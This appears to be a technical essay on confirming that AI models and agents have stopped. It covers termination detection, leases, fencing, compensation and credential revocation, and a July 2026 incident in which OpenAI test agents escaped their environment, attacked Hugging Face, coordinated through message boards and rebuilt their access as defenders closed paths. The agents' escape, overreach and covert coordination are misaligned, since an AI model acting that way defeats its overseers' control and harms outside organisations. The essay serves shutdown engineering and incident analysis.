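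Fischer, Lynch and Paterson (1985), in *Impossibility of Distributed Consensus with One Faulty Process*, studied consensus, in which a group of processes must all settle on the same value, 0 or 1. A large service faces this problem when several control machines hold copies of one setting, such as whether the model should be on or off. The paper assumes that the network delivers every message correctly but may take any length of time, and that at most one process may crash without warning. A process therefore cannot tell whether another has crashed or is only slow, and no protocol with fixed rules can guarantee that the remaining processes will ever decide.

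The proof relies on undecided states, in which both outcomes, 0 and 1, are still possible. At least one starting state must be undecided. Otherwise there would be two starting states, one bound to end in 0 and the other in 1, that differ only in the input of a single process. If that process crashed before sending anything, the others would behave identically from both states and reach the same decision, which is a contradiction. Fischer and colleagues then show that from any undecided state, the network can deliver the oldest waiting message, perhaps after some others, and leave the group undecided. If this goes on forever, every message arrives but no process ever decides. This can happen even if no process crashes, because a protocol that allows for a crash cannot wait to hear from every process.

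This theorem shows only that endless indecision is possible, though people often overstate it. It does not show that indecision is likely or that a group will reach a wrong decision. Fischer and colleagues point out that their result does not rule out practical solutions, which can assume more about timing or require only that the group decide with probability 1. They also give a protocol that works if a majority of the processes are running at the start and none crashes later.

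Chandra and Toueg (1996), in *Unreliable Failure Detectors for Reliable Distributed Systems*, showed how little extra information is enough. Each process in their model has a failure detector, a component that lists the processes it suspects of having crashed. The detector can be wrong and can correct its list. In a typical implementation, every process regularly sends a message to show that it is running. If a message is overdue, the detector adds the sender to its list. If the message later arrives, the detector removes the sender and waits longer the next time.

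For example, a detector might start with a timeout of 5 seconds and double it after each mistake. If one machine's messages keep arriving 90 seconds apart, the detector wrongly suspects that the machine has crashed at timeouts of 5, 10, 20, 40 and 80 seconds. A timeout of 160 seconds prevents the mistake, but the detector then needs 160 seconds to detect a real crash.

Chandra and Toueg judge failure detectors by completeness, which means that they eventually suspect every crashed process, and accuracy, which limits how often they suspect running ones. Consensus needs only weak forms of each, provided that a majority of processes keep running. Each crashed process must eventually be permanently suspected by at least one working process, and at least one working process must eventually no longer be suspected by any other working process. If a detector doesn't meet these conditions, the processes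 may never reach a decision, but they will not reach conflicting ones.

False suspicions matter much more to someone checking a shutdown, because if a detector wrongly lists a replica as crashed, the operator may report that the model has stopped while it is still producing text. Chandra and Toueg mention that Isis, an older system, handled false suspicions by forcing the suspected process to crash, which made the suspicion true. Cutting power to a machine that has lost contact with its cluster has the same effect.

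### All idle, with nothing on the way

Even if no machine crashes and every machine replies, the operator still needs to know what condition to check for. This is usually distributed termination, in which every process is idle and no message that could make one active is still in transit. Matocha and Camp (1998) give the rules behind this definition in *A taxonomy of distributed termination detection algorithms*. An active process can send messages and can become idle at any time. An idle process sends no work to others, and only a message can make it active again.

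If every process follows these rules, termination is permanent, because no active process is left to send a message that would restart the work. Atreya, Mittal and colleagues (2007), in *Efficient detection of a locally stable predicate in a distributed system*, call a property stable if it stays true once it becomes true. A stable property is much easier to check over a slow network, because a report that it holds is still correct when it arrives. "No replica is generating text" is not stable, because a job waiting in a queue can make it false a second later. Under the definition of termination, such a job counts as a message in transit.

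It might seem enough to ask each process whether it is idle. Suppose a controller does this with three worker processes, A, B and C:

| Time | Event | What A is doing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 s | A replies that it is idle | Idle |
| 2 s | C sends A a job and then becomes idle | Idle |
| 3 s | The job reaches A; B replies that it is idle | Working |
| 4 s | C replies that it is idle | Working |

The controller has three accurate "idle" replies, but A is working because the replies describe different moments and the work moved from C to A between them.

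Checking all three processes at exactly the same moment would not solve the problem. Between C sending the job and A receiving it, all three are idle, but the work is not over. The controller also has to find out about the message in transit from C to A, which would not show up if A and C reported only whether they were active.

### The four-counter method

*Algorithms for distributed termination detection* (Mattern, 1987) solves the problem by counting messages. Each process keeps separate running totals of the messages it has sent and received. A controller collects these totals in rounds, and a busy process waits until it is idle before replying. At the end of each round, the controller adds up all the messages sent and all the messages received.

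If the two sums differ, the work may not be over. If they match, it may still not be over, as the same three processes show:

1. At 1 second, A is idle and reports 0 sent and 0 received. B does the same.
2. At 2 seconds, C is still busy and sends a job to A.
3. A starts on the job. At 3 seconds it sends C a partial result and carries on working.
4. C receives the partial result, finishes and becomes idle. At 5 seconds it reports 1 sent and 1 received.

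The controller's sums are 1 sent and 1 received, so they match although A is still working. Because A reported before it received C's job and sent its partial result, the controller has counted the job as sent but not received, and the result as received but not sent. These two errors cancel out. *Revisiting Credit Distribution Algorithms for Distributed Termination Detection* (Bosilca, Bouteiller and colleagues, 2021) calls a message like A's an orphan, since the count includes its arrival but not its departure.

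The controller therefore runs another round. Before A finishes, it sends a job to B, and B completes it before reporting.

| Process | Round 1: sent / received | Round 2: sent / received | Round 3: sent / received |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 / 0 | 2 / 1 | 2 / 1 |
| B | 0 / 0 | 0 / 1 | 0 / 1 |
| C | 1 / 1 | 1 / 1 | 1 / 1 |
| Total | 1 / 1 | 3 / 3 | 3 / 3 |

In round 2 the sums match again, but they have risen from 1 to 3, so the match in round 1 did not mean that the work had ended. The match in round 2 could be misleading too, so the controller runs another round. In round 3 both sums equal both sums from round 2, and the controller reports that the work has ended.

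This works because the counters can only go up, so if the sums have not changed between two rounds, no individual counter has changed either. Each round starts after the previous one has ended. Between the two rounds, every process's counters therefore stood at the values it reported, and as many messages had arrived as had been sent, so none was in transit. Each process was idle when it first reported and had received nothing since, so it was still idle. The processes had therefore terminated before the last round began.

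Atreya and colleagues show that the four-counter method is one case of a general rule. If nothing relevant changes between two successive collections of reports, the reports describe a state the system was actually in, even though each collection alone may combine reports from different moments.

Engineers use this approach in practice. Kale (2018), writing on a mailing list for Charm++, a system for programming supercomputers, describes a detector that repeatedly checks whether the numbers of created and processed messages are equal and unchanged since the last check. The detector covers everything running on the system, so if two programs share the system, it reports nothing until both have finished. To find out whether one AI model had stopped, an operator of shared machines would need to count that model's messages separately.

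In the worst case, according to Matocha and Camp, methods of this kind need a round for every message in the original work. A shutdown may need only a few rounds, because the operator has already stopped new work from coming in.

Termination detection algorithms are harder to get right than they look. Mattern's bibliography marks an algorithm from the previous year as wrong. In *A Fault-Tolerant Version of Safra's Termination Detection Algorithm* (2026), Fokkink, Karlos and Tatman used software to explore the possible states of an earlier detector that one of them had helped publish, and found a subtle bug. They also found that an improved version by other researchers could announce termination too early. An operator's own script for polling replicas has probably had less scrutiny.

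### Work that spreads from a single start

The controller in Mattern's method has to know every process it should ask. Dijkstra and Scholten's earlier *Termination detection for diffusing computations* (1979) describes a method without this requirement, for work that starts at one machine and spreads as machines hand parts of it to others. Work spreads in much the same way when an agent starts sub-agents, which may start more of their own.

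In their scheme, a process must eventually send back a signal for every message that gives it work. Each process counts the signals it is still waiting for. A process's parent is the one whose message made it active. The process sends its parent the last signal only when it is idle and is not waiting for any more signals itself. The parents and children form a tree, which grows as the work spreads and shrinks back to the starting process as the work ends.

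Suppose a main agent gives jobs to sub-agents A and B, so it is owed two signals:

1. A starts another sub-agent, C. A is now owed one signal.
2. B finishes and signals the main agent, which is still owed one.
3. C needs help and sends B a job. B wakes up, this time with C as its parent.
4. A finishes its own part but cannot signal yet, because it is waiting for C.
5. B finishes and signals C. C finishes and signals A, and A signals the main agent.

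The main agent is now owed nothing, so all the work has ended. It needed no record that C existed or that B had started work again.

The scheme adds one signal for every message. If C crashes without signalling, A never reports, and the main agent keeps waiting even though nothing may be running. This is inconvenient but safe. However, if C starts a program on a rented server without using the scheme, no agent waits for a signal about it, and the main agent reports that all work has ended while the program is still running.

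### Assumptions that a public AI service breaks

Mattern's method is reliable if the controller has a complete list of processes, their counts are correct and no messages come from outside. A company running a batch of documents through a model on its own isolated cluster can meet all these conditions, but a public service has trouble meeting each of them.

Within a single cluster, the orchestrator has a list of replicas, but the list keeps changing as an autoscaler adds and removes them. A replica that shuts down loses its message counters unless the system saves them first. If it had received five messages and sent three, the system's totals for messages sent and received would no longer match, even after all work had ended. Outside the operator's clusters there may be no list, for example when a customer runs the model on its own servers or somebody has copied the weights.

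Counts can be wrong even when no software falsifies them. Suppose an application puts two jobs in a queue that sometimes delivers a job twice. The workers receive and finish the first job twice, while the second job is delayed. The counts are 2 sent and 2 received in two consecutive rounds, so the controller announces termination while the second job is still waiting. Giving each job a unique number and counting it once would prevent this. But the controller would still depend on what the software records about itself, whereas a speed sensor measures the disc directly.

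A public service doesn't meet the condition on outside messages, because it exists to accept them. Any user's request can wake an idle replica, so termination is no longer permanent. The operator can restore the condition by closing the gateways before counting, but also has to cancel scheduled jobs, which start without any message arriving. Agents are harder to handle, because an agent that has called another company's system is idle while it waits, and the reply that will wake it comes from a system the count doesn't include.

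Crashes make termination even harder to detect. Fokkink and colleagues explain that detecting it despite crashes requires a failure detector that never suspects a running process and eventually notices every crash. This requirement is much stricter than the one Chandra and Toueg set for consensus. Engineers can build such a detector if they know an upper limit on network delay, which brings back the problem of the silent machine in Virginia. Fokkink and colleagues also assume that a crashed process never comes back, but on a Kubernetes cluster, crashed containers restart within minutes.

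### Permission that runs out

So far the operator has needed replies from every process. A lease is permission to act that lapses at a set time unless it is renewed, and it lets the operator draw a conclusion even when a process doesn't reply. *Leases* (Gray and Cheriton, 1989) proposed the method for shared files. A workstation received a copy of a file and permission to use it for, say, 10 seconds. If the workstation lost contact and someone else wanted to change the file, the server only had to wait for the lease to run out.

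An operator could apply the same idea to the replicas of a model:

1. A replica asks a lease server for permission to run and notes the time on its own clock.
2. The server grants it 60 seconds.
3. The replica asks for a renewal every 20 seconds.
4. Before generating each token, it checks that no more than 60 seconds have passed since it sent its last successful request.
5. To stop the model, the operator makes the server refuse all renewals.

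The replica stops if no renewal arrives, whether the renewal was refused or the network was lost, so no stop command has to reach it.

The operator also knows how long to wait. Suppose the replica's clock may be wrong by up to 1 percent. If it runs slow, it shows 60 seconds when the true time elapsed is

60 / 0.99 ≈ 60.6 seconds.

Every replica that follows the rule has stopped by 60.6 seconds after the last grant, including any that the operator cannot contact. The server's clock may be running 1 percent fast, so the operator should wait until it shows that 60.6 × 1.01 ≈ 61.2 seconds have passed.

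This is consistent with Fischer, Lynch and Paterson, who assumed that processes had no clocks they could use for timeouts. The lease depends on a limit on clock error instead of message delay. Quartz clocks usually drift by far less than 1 percent, so assuming such a limit is usually safe.

The replica has to start its count when it sends the request, not when the reply arrives. Otherwise a grant that spent 90 seconds in the network would give it a fresh minute on arrival. Gray and Cheriton account for the delay with a formula for the time that the holder can actually use:

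usable time = max(0, lease term − delivery time − clock allowance).

A 60-second lease has 59.3 usable seconds after subtracting 0.1 seconds for delivery and 0.6 for clock error, but none if delivery takes 90 seconds.

The limit also depends on how often the replica checks its lease. If it checked only before starting a new answer, it could begin a 5,000-token report just before the lease ended and keep writing for another 100 seconds, which would raise the limit from about 61 seconds to about 161.

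As with expiring chip licences, a shorter term stops the model sooner but leaves less time to repair a fault in the server. With the figures above, such a fault stops the first replicas after about 40 seconds and all of them after a minute. Ten thousand replicas that each renew every 20 seconds send 500 requests a second, which is a small load for a large service. Gray and Cheriton calculated that, for their file server, 10-second leases would keep the total load within 5 percent of that with permanent leases.

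### A process that wakes too late

The limit of 60.6 seconds applies to a replica that checks its lease and acts on the result immediately. But a computer can pause a process between the check and the action. Kleppmann lists several causes, including an accidental SIGSTOP signal and garbage collection, in which a program halts to clear unused memory. Such pauses are usually short, but some have lasted minutes.

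Suppose a worker process carries out an agent's instructions by writing to a customer's database:

| Time since the lease began | Event |
|---|---|
| 59 s | The worker checks its lease, which is valid, and prepares to write |
| 59.1 s | The machine pauses the worker |
| 61 s | The lease has ended, and the operator concludes that the worker has stopped |
| 180 s | The worker resumes and sends the write |

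For two minutes the operator's conclusion looks correct. Then the worker resumes where it paused, after the check. A second check just before the write would not help, because the worker could pause after that one too. A slow network can produce the same result even if the worker never pauses, since a write sent at 59 seconds may reach the database at 149 seconds.

Kleppmann's remedy is to have the database refuse the late write. Each new lease comes with a fencing token, a number higher than the number on any earlier lease. The client attaches its token to every write, and the database stores the highest number it has received. In Kleppmann's example, one client holds token 33 and pauses until its lease runs out. Another client obtains a lease with token 34 and writes to the database. When the first client resumes and sends its write, the database rejects it because 33 is lower than 34.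 The software company Hazelcast documents the same sequence for a lock in one of its products.

This scheme was designed for handing work from one process to another, but when an operator stops a model, no successor takes over. The database may therefore never receive token 34, in which case it will still accept token 33. The operator can obtain token 34 and send it to the database, but it must arrive before the late write does. Alternatively, the token can include the time at which the lease ends, and the database can compare that with its own clock. This requires no message from the operator, but the database's clock must be reasonably accurate.

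Kleppmann disagrees with Gray and Cheriton about how far to trust clocks. Gray and Cheriton considered clock failures much less common than crashes or lost messages. Kleppmann, criticising a locking method called Redlock, describes how a single clock jumping forward can lead two clients to hold the same lock at once. Salvatore Sanfilippo, who designed Redlock, published a rebuttal, and Kleppmann conceded some points but not the conclusion. When stopping a model, how far to trust clocks depends on what a late action could do. A replica that writes one extra paragraph because its clock is wrong does little harm, but a worker that can make payments should have to pass a token check.

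### How far a lease resembles an energy supply

The cutting disc needs current to keep turning, and a replica with a lease needs renewals to keep generating text, so a broken connection stops either one. Both stop within a limited time, which depends on the brake and speed for the disc, and on the lease term and clock error for the replica.

However, a lease is only a rule in software, so a processor can keep computing without one, unlike a motor that has lost its current. A programming error can make a replica skip the lease check, and anyone who runs a copy of the weights on other machines can leave the check out. Operators can reduce the risk of an error by using a small separate program to kill the replica when its lease ends, much as a safety relay works independently of a drive's speed control. This program cannot stop copies on machines where nobody has installed it.

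Hazelcast's *Distributed Locks are Dead; Long Live Distributed Locks!* points out that a distributed lock works only if every component of the system takes part in the protocol. Engineers can stop a motor by putting a switch in its supply, without changing anything else in the factory. But if a worker can reach 12 databases, all 12 have to check its tokens to block its late actions. If only 11 do, the worker can still write to the twelfth when it resumes, just as a motor with a second, unswitched supply can keep turning after someone cuts the first.

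## Stopping AI agents that have acted on outside systems

Stopping a replica does not undo the writes an agent has already made. An agent that has worked for an hour may have made hundreds, in systems that belong to several companies. A fencing token can block a worker's late write to a database, but it does not reverse the writes that arrived in time.

### What an agent leaves behind

An agent's instruction takes effect when another system accepts it. That system's own storage and power then maintain the effect, even if the model stops running.

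| Effect | What keeps it in place | How someone can end it | What may remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| File | The storage service | Delete it | Copies made by other people or programs |
| Account | The service's list of users | Delete or disable it | Anything the agent did with it |
| Scheduled task | The scheduler | Delete the schedule | Results of earlier runs |
| Running program | The machine it runs on | Kill it or shut down the machine | Programs it has started elsewhere |
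| Payment | The bank's records | Obtain a refund | Fees, and goods already on their way |
| Message | The recipient's inbox | Send a correction | Whatever the recipient did after reading it |

An administrator of the outside system can usually delete a file or an account without anyone else's help. Getting a refund requires the cooperation of whoever received the money, and nobody can make recipients forget a message they have already read.

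Some effects also produce new ones. A forgotten program, unlike a file that only takes up space, can keep creating files and accounts. If the program has a key to another company's model, it can even continue the agent's loop by using that model to write the instructions.

To find these effects, the operator needs a log of what the agent did. The best place to keep it is the ordinary program that carries out the agent's instructions, because every direct action passes through that program. Even this log can miss a lot. If the agent ran a script that created 50 accounts, the log may contain only one entry, for the script.

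### A purchase stopped after three of five steps

Suppose an office has an agent buy 20 chairs. The agent has to:

1. reserve the chairs with the seller;
2. pay €3,000;
3. book a van to deliver them on Thursday, for €150;
4. enter the purchase in the office's accounts;
5. email the delivery date to the office manager.

The operator shuts down the agent right after step 3. The agent takes no further action, but the seller has the money and the van is booked. The driver still arrives on Thursday with 20 chairs, and nobody in the office is expecting them.

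A restart can make this worse if the purchase came from a queue, because the job returns to the queue and a new agent starts from step 1. It finds no entry in the accounts and buys another 20 chairs. Engineers can prevent the second payment with an idempotency key, a unique number that the software attaches to every request for the same job. A payment service that receives the same number twice returns the first result instead of paying again. This works only if the service supports such keys and the restarted software uses the same number.

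Instead of killing the agent at once, the operator can allow a controlled finish. The software then either completes the remaining steps or reverses the earlier ones. Suppose the seller keeps €60 of any refund and the van company charges €40 for a cancellation:

| | Immediate kill | Complete the purchase | Reverse the purchase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chairs | Paid for | Paid for | Back on sale |
| Cost to the office | €3,150 | €3,150 | €100 |
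| Van | Booked | Booked | Cancelled |
| Entry in the accounts | Missing | Correct | Missing for the €100 |
| Office manager | Unaware | Expects the delivery | Unaware |
| Actions after the stop command | 0 | 2 | 3 |

The choice resembles the one between stop categories 0 and 1. A controlled finish needs a time limit, as braking under power does. If each action takes 10 seconds, a 30-second limit allows either kind of finish, and the operator's software can kill any agent still acting after that.

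An operator who no longer trusts the agent should not leave the cleanup to it. An ordinary program can read the log and cancel the van and the order without running an AI model.

The log may not show what happened if the agent was stopped in the middle of a step. If the agent had sent a payment request but not yet received a reply, the log contains a request without a result, and the operator has to ask the bank whether the money moved.

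### Compensating actions

Database designers worked on a similar problem in the 1980s. A conventional database transaction takes effect completely or not at all. To guarantee this, the database may have to lock other users out of the affected data until the transaction ends, which is impractical if it lasts for hours.

Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem, in *Sagas* (1987), proposed splitting a long transaction into short ones, T₁ to Tₙ, each of which takes effect separately. Each step Tᵢ that the system may have to reverse also has a compensating transaction Cᵢ. The system guarantees that one of two sequences will happen:

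T₁, T₂, …, Tₙ

or

T₁, …, Tⱼ, Cⱼ, …, C₁

where j is the last step completed before the failure. For the chairs, j is 3, so the second sequence is: reserve, pay, book the van, cancel the van, get a refund, release the chairs. Reversing the steps in this order matters because later steps can depend on earlier ones. If the agent released the chairs first, the seller could sell them to someone else while the van was still on its way to collect them.

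Compensation does not exactly restore the earlier state. While the chairs were reserved, another customer may have found them out of stock and bought elsewhere. The bank's records show a payment and a refund, and the office has lost €100. Garcia-Molina and Salem accepted this, because a compensating transaction only has to reverse what a step meant to the business. Compensation can also fail, for instance because the van company's website is down, and a person may then have to step in. The paper also describes forward recovery, in which the system saves its progress and continues from there after a failure.

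In a saga, programmers know the steps in advance and write a compensation for each. An agent chooses its steps as it goes, so its designers would have to write a compensation for each tool instead. A tool that creates accounts would come with another that deletes them, and the log would record which accounts to delete.

Some of an agent's actions cannot be fully undone. Nobody can restore a deleted file that had no backup. If an agent publishes a password, its owner can change it, but that does not recover anything a reader has already used the password to take.

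A delay can help with irreversible acts such as sending email. If every email waits in an outbox for 10 minutes, an operator who stops the agent within that time can still delete the unsent message. However, an agent that arranges meetings by email would then need an extra 10 minutes for each message, so designers may prefer to delay only the more serious acts, or to have a person approve them.

### Revoking an agent's credentials

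Reversing an agent's past acts doesn't prevent new ones, but the operator can prevent them by revoking the agent's credentials, which play much the same role as a motor's power supply. Without a valid credential, an outside service rejects the agent's requests even if the replica is still running. How soon the service starts rejecting them depends on how it checks credentials.

Some services look up the credential in a central list on every request. Once an administrator deletes an entry, the next request with that credential fails. But this adds a query to every request, and users cannot access the service if the list is unavailable.

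Many services accept signed tokens. The issuer writes the holder's identity, permissions and an expiry time into the token and signs it with a secret key. The service checks the signature with a matching public key and compares the expiry time with its own clock. These checks don't require contacting the issuer, so the service can keep accepting the token until it expires, even if the issuer has since withdrawn the holder's access.

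Suppose an agent receives a one-hour token at 12:00 and the operator revokes its access at 12:05. The issuer will not renew the token, but services continue to accept it until 13:00. An agent that makes one request a second can make another 3,300 in those 55 minutes. Five-minute tokens would limit the delay to five minutes but require 12 times as many renewals. Leases involve the same tradeoff.

The issuer can send services a list of revoked tokens, but this brings back some of the work that signed tokens were meant to save. It can also replace the signing key and have services reject the old one. This ends the agent's access quickly but invalidates every other token signed with that key, so many other users have to log in again. If somebody has stolen the key, the issuer has little choice but to replace it, because the thief can produce new tokens faster than anyone can revoke them.

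Revoking the agent's original credential does not affect any accounts the agent has created, because those accounts have their own passwords. The operator should first prevent the creation of new credentials, then find and revoke the existing ones. Many databases check a password only when a connection starts, so an administrator must also close any open connections.

### The July 2026 incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their isolated environment and broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of how well a model can exploit software flaws. According to OpenAI's technical report, most of the activity came from an internal research model that the company never meant to release. GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model, also took part. After the incident,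 a bill was introduced in Congress.

The shutdown happened in stages. The numbers in the table refer to the five meanings of "stopped": no inference (1), no access for users (2), no waiting jobs (3), no continuing effects (4) and no usable weights (5).

| July | Measure | Meaning it served | What remained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5–6 | OpenAI revoked credentials and rebuilt a shared service | 4, in part | The models and their tests |
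| 13 | Hugging Face cut off network access | 4, in its own systems | Agents running at OpenAI; copied data |
| 19 | OpenAI began stopping ExploitGym runs | 1, for those runs | Accounts and programs the agents had created |
| 20 | OpenAI removed pods, accounts and message stores | 4, in its own systems; 3, in part | Files and accounts at other companies |
| 20 | OpenAI blocked new ExploitGym runs | 3, for that test | Other uses of the same models |
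| By 23 | Staff reported the research model's family shut down; OpenAI locked its weights | 1, and 5 in part | At least one more checkpoint |
| 25 | OpenAI stopped training and inference of the main model and its derivatives | 1 | The same checkpoint |
| 29 | OpenAI shut down that checkpoint | 1 | Weights in restricted storage |

None of these measures served meaning 2. Only a few OpenAI staff used the research model, and GPT-5.6 Sol remained available to customers.

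### Activity resumes after a rebuild

OpenAI had an earlier chance to stop the tests. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, which responders traced to an ExploitGym run. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*, on-call staff decided they did not need to stop the run.

On 4 July, heavy use by the agents brought down Artifactory, a service that supplied them with software packages. Responders found that someone had gained administrator control of the service. They took it offline, kept its storage as evidence and revoked the agents' credentials. A rebuilt version went online at 01:16 UTC on 6 July, without the shared credential that many research workloads had used.

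Just before 13:00 that day, three attempts to reach outside addresses through the service failed. A check at that moment would have suggested the repair had worked. OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July. At 00:06 on 8 July, less than 47 hours after the rebuilt service had started, agents reached the internet again.

The agents had also used the old service as a message board to leave information for one another. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the rebuild cleared this board as a side effect. The leaders of the response did not yet know how important the board was. By the afternoon of 8 July, agents had started another one.

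The rebuild removed many of the agents' effects, but OpenAI then restarted the tests that had produced them. Cleaning up can satisfy meaning 4 only while no agent is producing new effects.

### Hugging Face cuts off access

The first recorded action in the Hugging Face intrusion took place at 02:28 UTC on 9 July. According to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, the last came at 14:14 on 13 July, after the security team had cut network access. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *How an OpenAI Agent Breached Hugging Face* reports that the agent rebuilt its access whenever defenders closed a path, so closing paths individually had not been enough to stop it.

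Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, describes how the company removed the intruder's footholds, rebuilt the affected machines, and revoked and replaced the affected credentials. The company also began replacing other credentials, a sensible precaution when nobody can be certain which ones an intruder has copied.

Hugging Face could not stop the inference because it did not yet know which model was behind the intrusion or who was running it. It could remove the agents' access to its own systems, which achieved meaning 4 on those systems.

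The agents' activity may have been declining anyway. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents had used the main message board and about 700 of them had joined the attack on Hugging Face. Many of the agents' runs ended early on 12 July, and the investigators did not know why. The quiet at Hugging Face after 13 July could therefore have been caused by its staff's response, by the runs ending, or by both, but the staff could see only their own response.

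The agents were still active after activity at Hugging Face subsided. According to OpenAI, agents turned to its own internal networks from 13 to 19 July.

### From the alert to the last checkpoint

A monitoring tool at OpenAI raised the decisive alert at 12:03 UTC on 19 July. Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37, five hours and 34 minutes later. In between, agents read 956 stored secrets, such as keys and passwords, and one created an administrator account at 16:48. Responders deleted that account at 00:55 the next morning, more than seven hours after they began stopping the runs. Until then, any program with the account's credentials could have used it, even if the agent that created it was no longer running.

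In the first hours of 20 July, responders also stopped six pods that the agents had created, removed 22 administrator accounts and disabled 311 repositories that had served as message boards. The pods could run without further instructions, and anyone with the passwords could use the accounts. The repositories did nothing by themselves, but an agent that started later could read the messages and continue the work.

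OpenAI then blocked ExploitGym from running anywhere. It also began fully rebuilding the compromised cluster and initially blocked outbound network access for all workloads in the research environment.

The clean-up had to cover stored data as well as running programs. On 19 July, in a separate test, agents based on a different internal model found key material that earlier agents had left in the package service's cache, and used it to create a new administrator credential. They could still have done this if OpenAI had shut down every replica of the first model the day before. OpenAI notes that the agents did not need to keep a program of their own in the service, since they could create new credentials at any time.

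Deleting everything immediately would also have destroyed useful evidence. The agents had stored files in an account at another company, and OpenAI copied the files before removing them. Responders found Hugging Face credentials in the files and contacted Hugging Face. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, recounts that OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke the credentials and learned that it had already done so because of the attack. OpenAI's report specifies that Hugging Face had already replaced two of them. This helped OpenAI realise that its own agents were probably responsible for the attack.

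Shutting down the model took longer. By 23 July, staff had reported that all workloads of the research model's family were shut down, and OpenAI had locked down the weights. But according to the report, OpenAI stopped all training and inference related to the main model and models derived from it on 25 July. The report does not explain the discrepancy. The earlier shutdown may not have included some training runs or derived models.

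In an update on 28 July, OpenAI (2026) said it had deactivated and encrypted the research model and restricted access to it. The next day, staff shut down another checkpoint from the same family. A checkpoint is a copy of a model's weights saved during training, and one training run can produce many. The second shutdown does not contradict the update, which concerned only the main model, but the 23 July report about the whole family had been incomplete.

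Staff may have overlooked the extra checkpoint because it had little traffic. Someone who looks for a model by its requests will find the busy copies first. Confirming that a whole family has stopped requires a complete list of its checkpoints, just as Mattern's method requires a complete list of processes.

OpenAI chose to keep the weights. It moved the checkpoints into restricted storage, removed the available copies from their original locations and began changing the encryption keys. The model is therefore stopped in meaning 1 but not in meaning 5, since people with the right access could load it again. Keeping the weights also lets researchers study what went wrong.

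### OpenAI's new halt procedures

OpenAI's main procedural change is to make pausing the default when staff are unsure. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), which the company published on 18 August, describes a monitoring system that examines a model's internal activity, available reasoning and tool use. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the system detecting something worrying. If the alert concerns a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

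Staff therefore no longer have to prove that a run is dangerous before they stop it. ISO's rule that anyone may press an emergency stop without first working out the consequences serves a similar purpose. Under OpenAI's new rule, the alert of 27 June would probably have led to a pause if the system had given it the highest priority, because responders had confirmed that the activity was real. On 19 July, a pause 30 minutes after the alert would have come at 12:33, before the agents read the 956 secrets at 14:43.

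The rule allows up to an hour between detection and a pause, and it works only if the behaviour is detected. OpenAI estimates that its current system would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. However, the company had used its investigation of the incident to make the monitor better at recognising this kind of behaviour, so the estimate is weaker evidence of how soon the system would notice something unfamiliar.

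OpenAI is also developing company-wide tools to find and halt evaluations by type of workload, type of agent or test. Responders could then stop every ExploitGym run with one command. In machine safety terms, they could choose the span of control, meaning how much a single stop command halts. The tools can find only correctly labeled runs, so they could still miss an unregistered checkpoint.

OpenAI is working on a mechanism that would reduce the dependence on people by ending an evaluation if paged staff do not respond within a short time. It calls fully autonomous shutdown an "end goal" for severe cases. The company is also setting clearer rules on who may stop a run and who may approve its restart, a decision that mattered on 7 July.

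By December 2026, the 30-minute rule had been in place for more than three months. Since August, OpenAI has required monitoring of all reinforcement learning (training by reward) and evaluations in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. For its stronger Astra models, the requirement covers all use with tools. Monitoring adds roughly 20 percent to the compute used for the inference it covers. OpenAI was still developing the halt tools and the automatic ending of unanswered alerts when it described them in late August.

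Organisations that AI agents attack need their own procedures, because they cannot wait for the agents' operator to notice the attack. In *CISA calls for faster containment of agentic AI intrusions*, Eddy (2026) reports that the US cybersecurity agency issued guidance on defensive measures in December.

### Remnants outside OpenAI's control

OpenAI's halt procedures apply to its own workloads. According to OpenAI, the models in the Hugging Face intrusion also used four accounts on four other services, one to store data and another to relay traffic and stage files. OpenAI can notify the owners of those services, but the owners have to close the accounts or change the passwords themselves.

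Copied data is harder to deal with. The agents downloaded four of Hugging Face's private code repositories and placed some private data in public datasets. Hugging Face can replace a stolen password and delete a public dataset from its site, but it can't delete any copies that strangers have already downloaded or make source code secret again once someone has read it.

Credentials can also remain valid after the agents that obtained them are paused. On 9 July, agents obtained access tokens for the package service that were valid for a year. OpenAI removed the service from the research environment, so agents there could no longer use the tokens. If the tokens had been for another company's service, OpenAI would have had to ask that company to reject them.

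Ending a run and deleting every pod and account would still leave what the model learned in training, which is stored in its weights. OpenAI found that training had rewarded some of the behaviour behind the incident, such as probing the test environment for unintended tools. That behaviour could reappear if someone later loaded a saved checkpoint. A model derived from the original may also inherit it, which may be why OpenAI also stopped the derivatives on 25 July.

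## What shutdown orders for AI models ask for, and how one was carried out

In July 2026, OpenAI decided for itself which models to switch off and which weights to keep. A government that orders a shutdown has to specify those choices clearly enough for a company to follow and an inspector to check. Lawmakers in Washington, Sacramento and Brussels have each tried to do this, with different results. In June 2026, Anthropic carried out an order to withdraw two models, and one customer's test calls recorded the minute access ended.

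### The American bill

Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced their kill switch bill on 23 July 2026 as H.R. 9917. U.S. Congress' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would have the Department of Homeland Security require large AI companies to maintain the technical ability to do four things:

1. stop inference of a model;
2. end users' access to it;
3. suspend access for particular accounts, users or patterns of use that pose a risk;
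4. "shut down" the model.

The bill covers models whose training used more than $100 million worth of computing. If the department finds that a "covered incident" has occurred, it may order the company to take proportionate action, including any of these four steps. The company must then preserve the model's weights and telemetry (records of its operation), notify operators and users where practicable, and confirm that it has carried out the order. The department must verify this through an audit, telemetry, an on-site inspection or another forensic review. Defying an order could cost a company up to $20 million a day. A company may ask the department to reconsider within 48 hours, but the order stays in force in the meantime.

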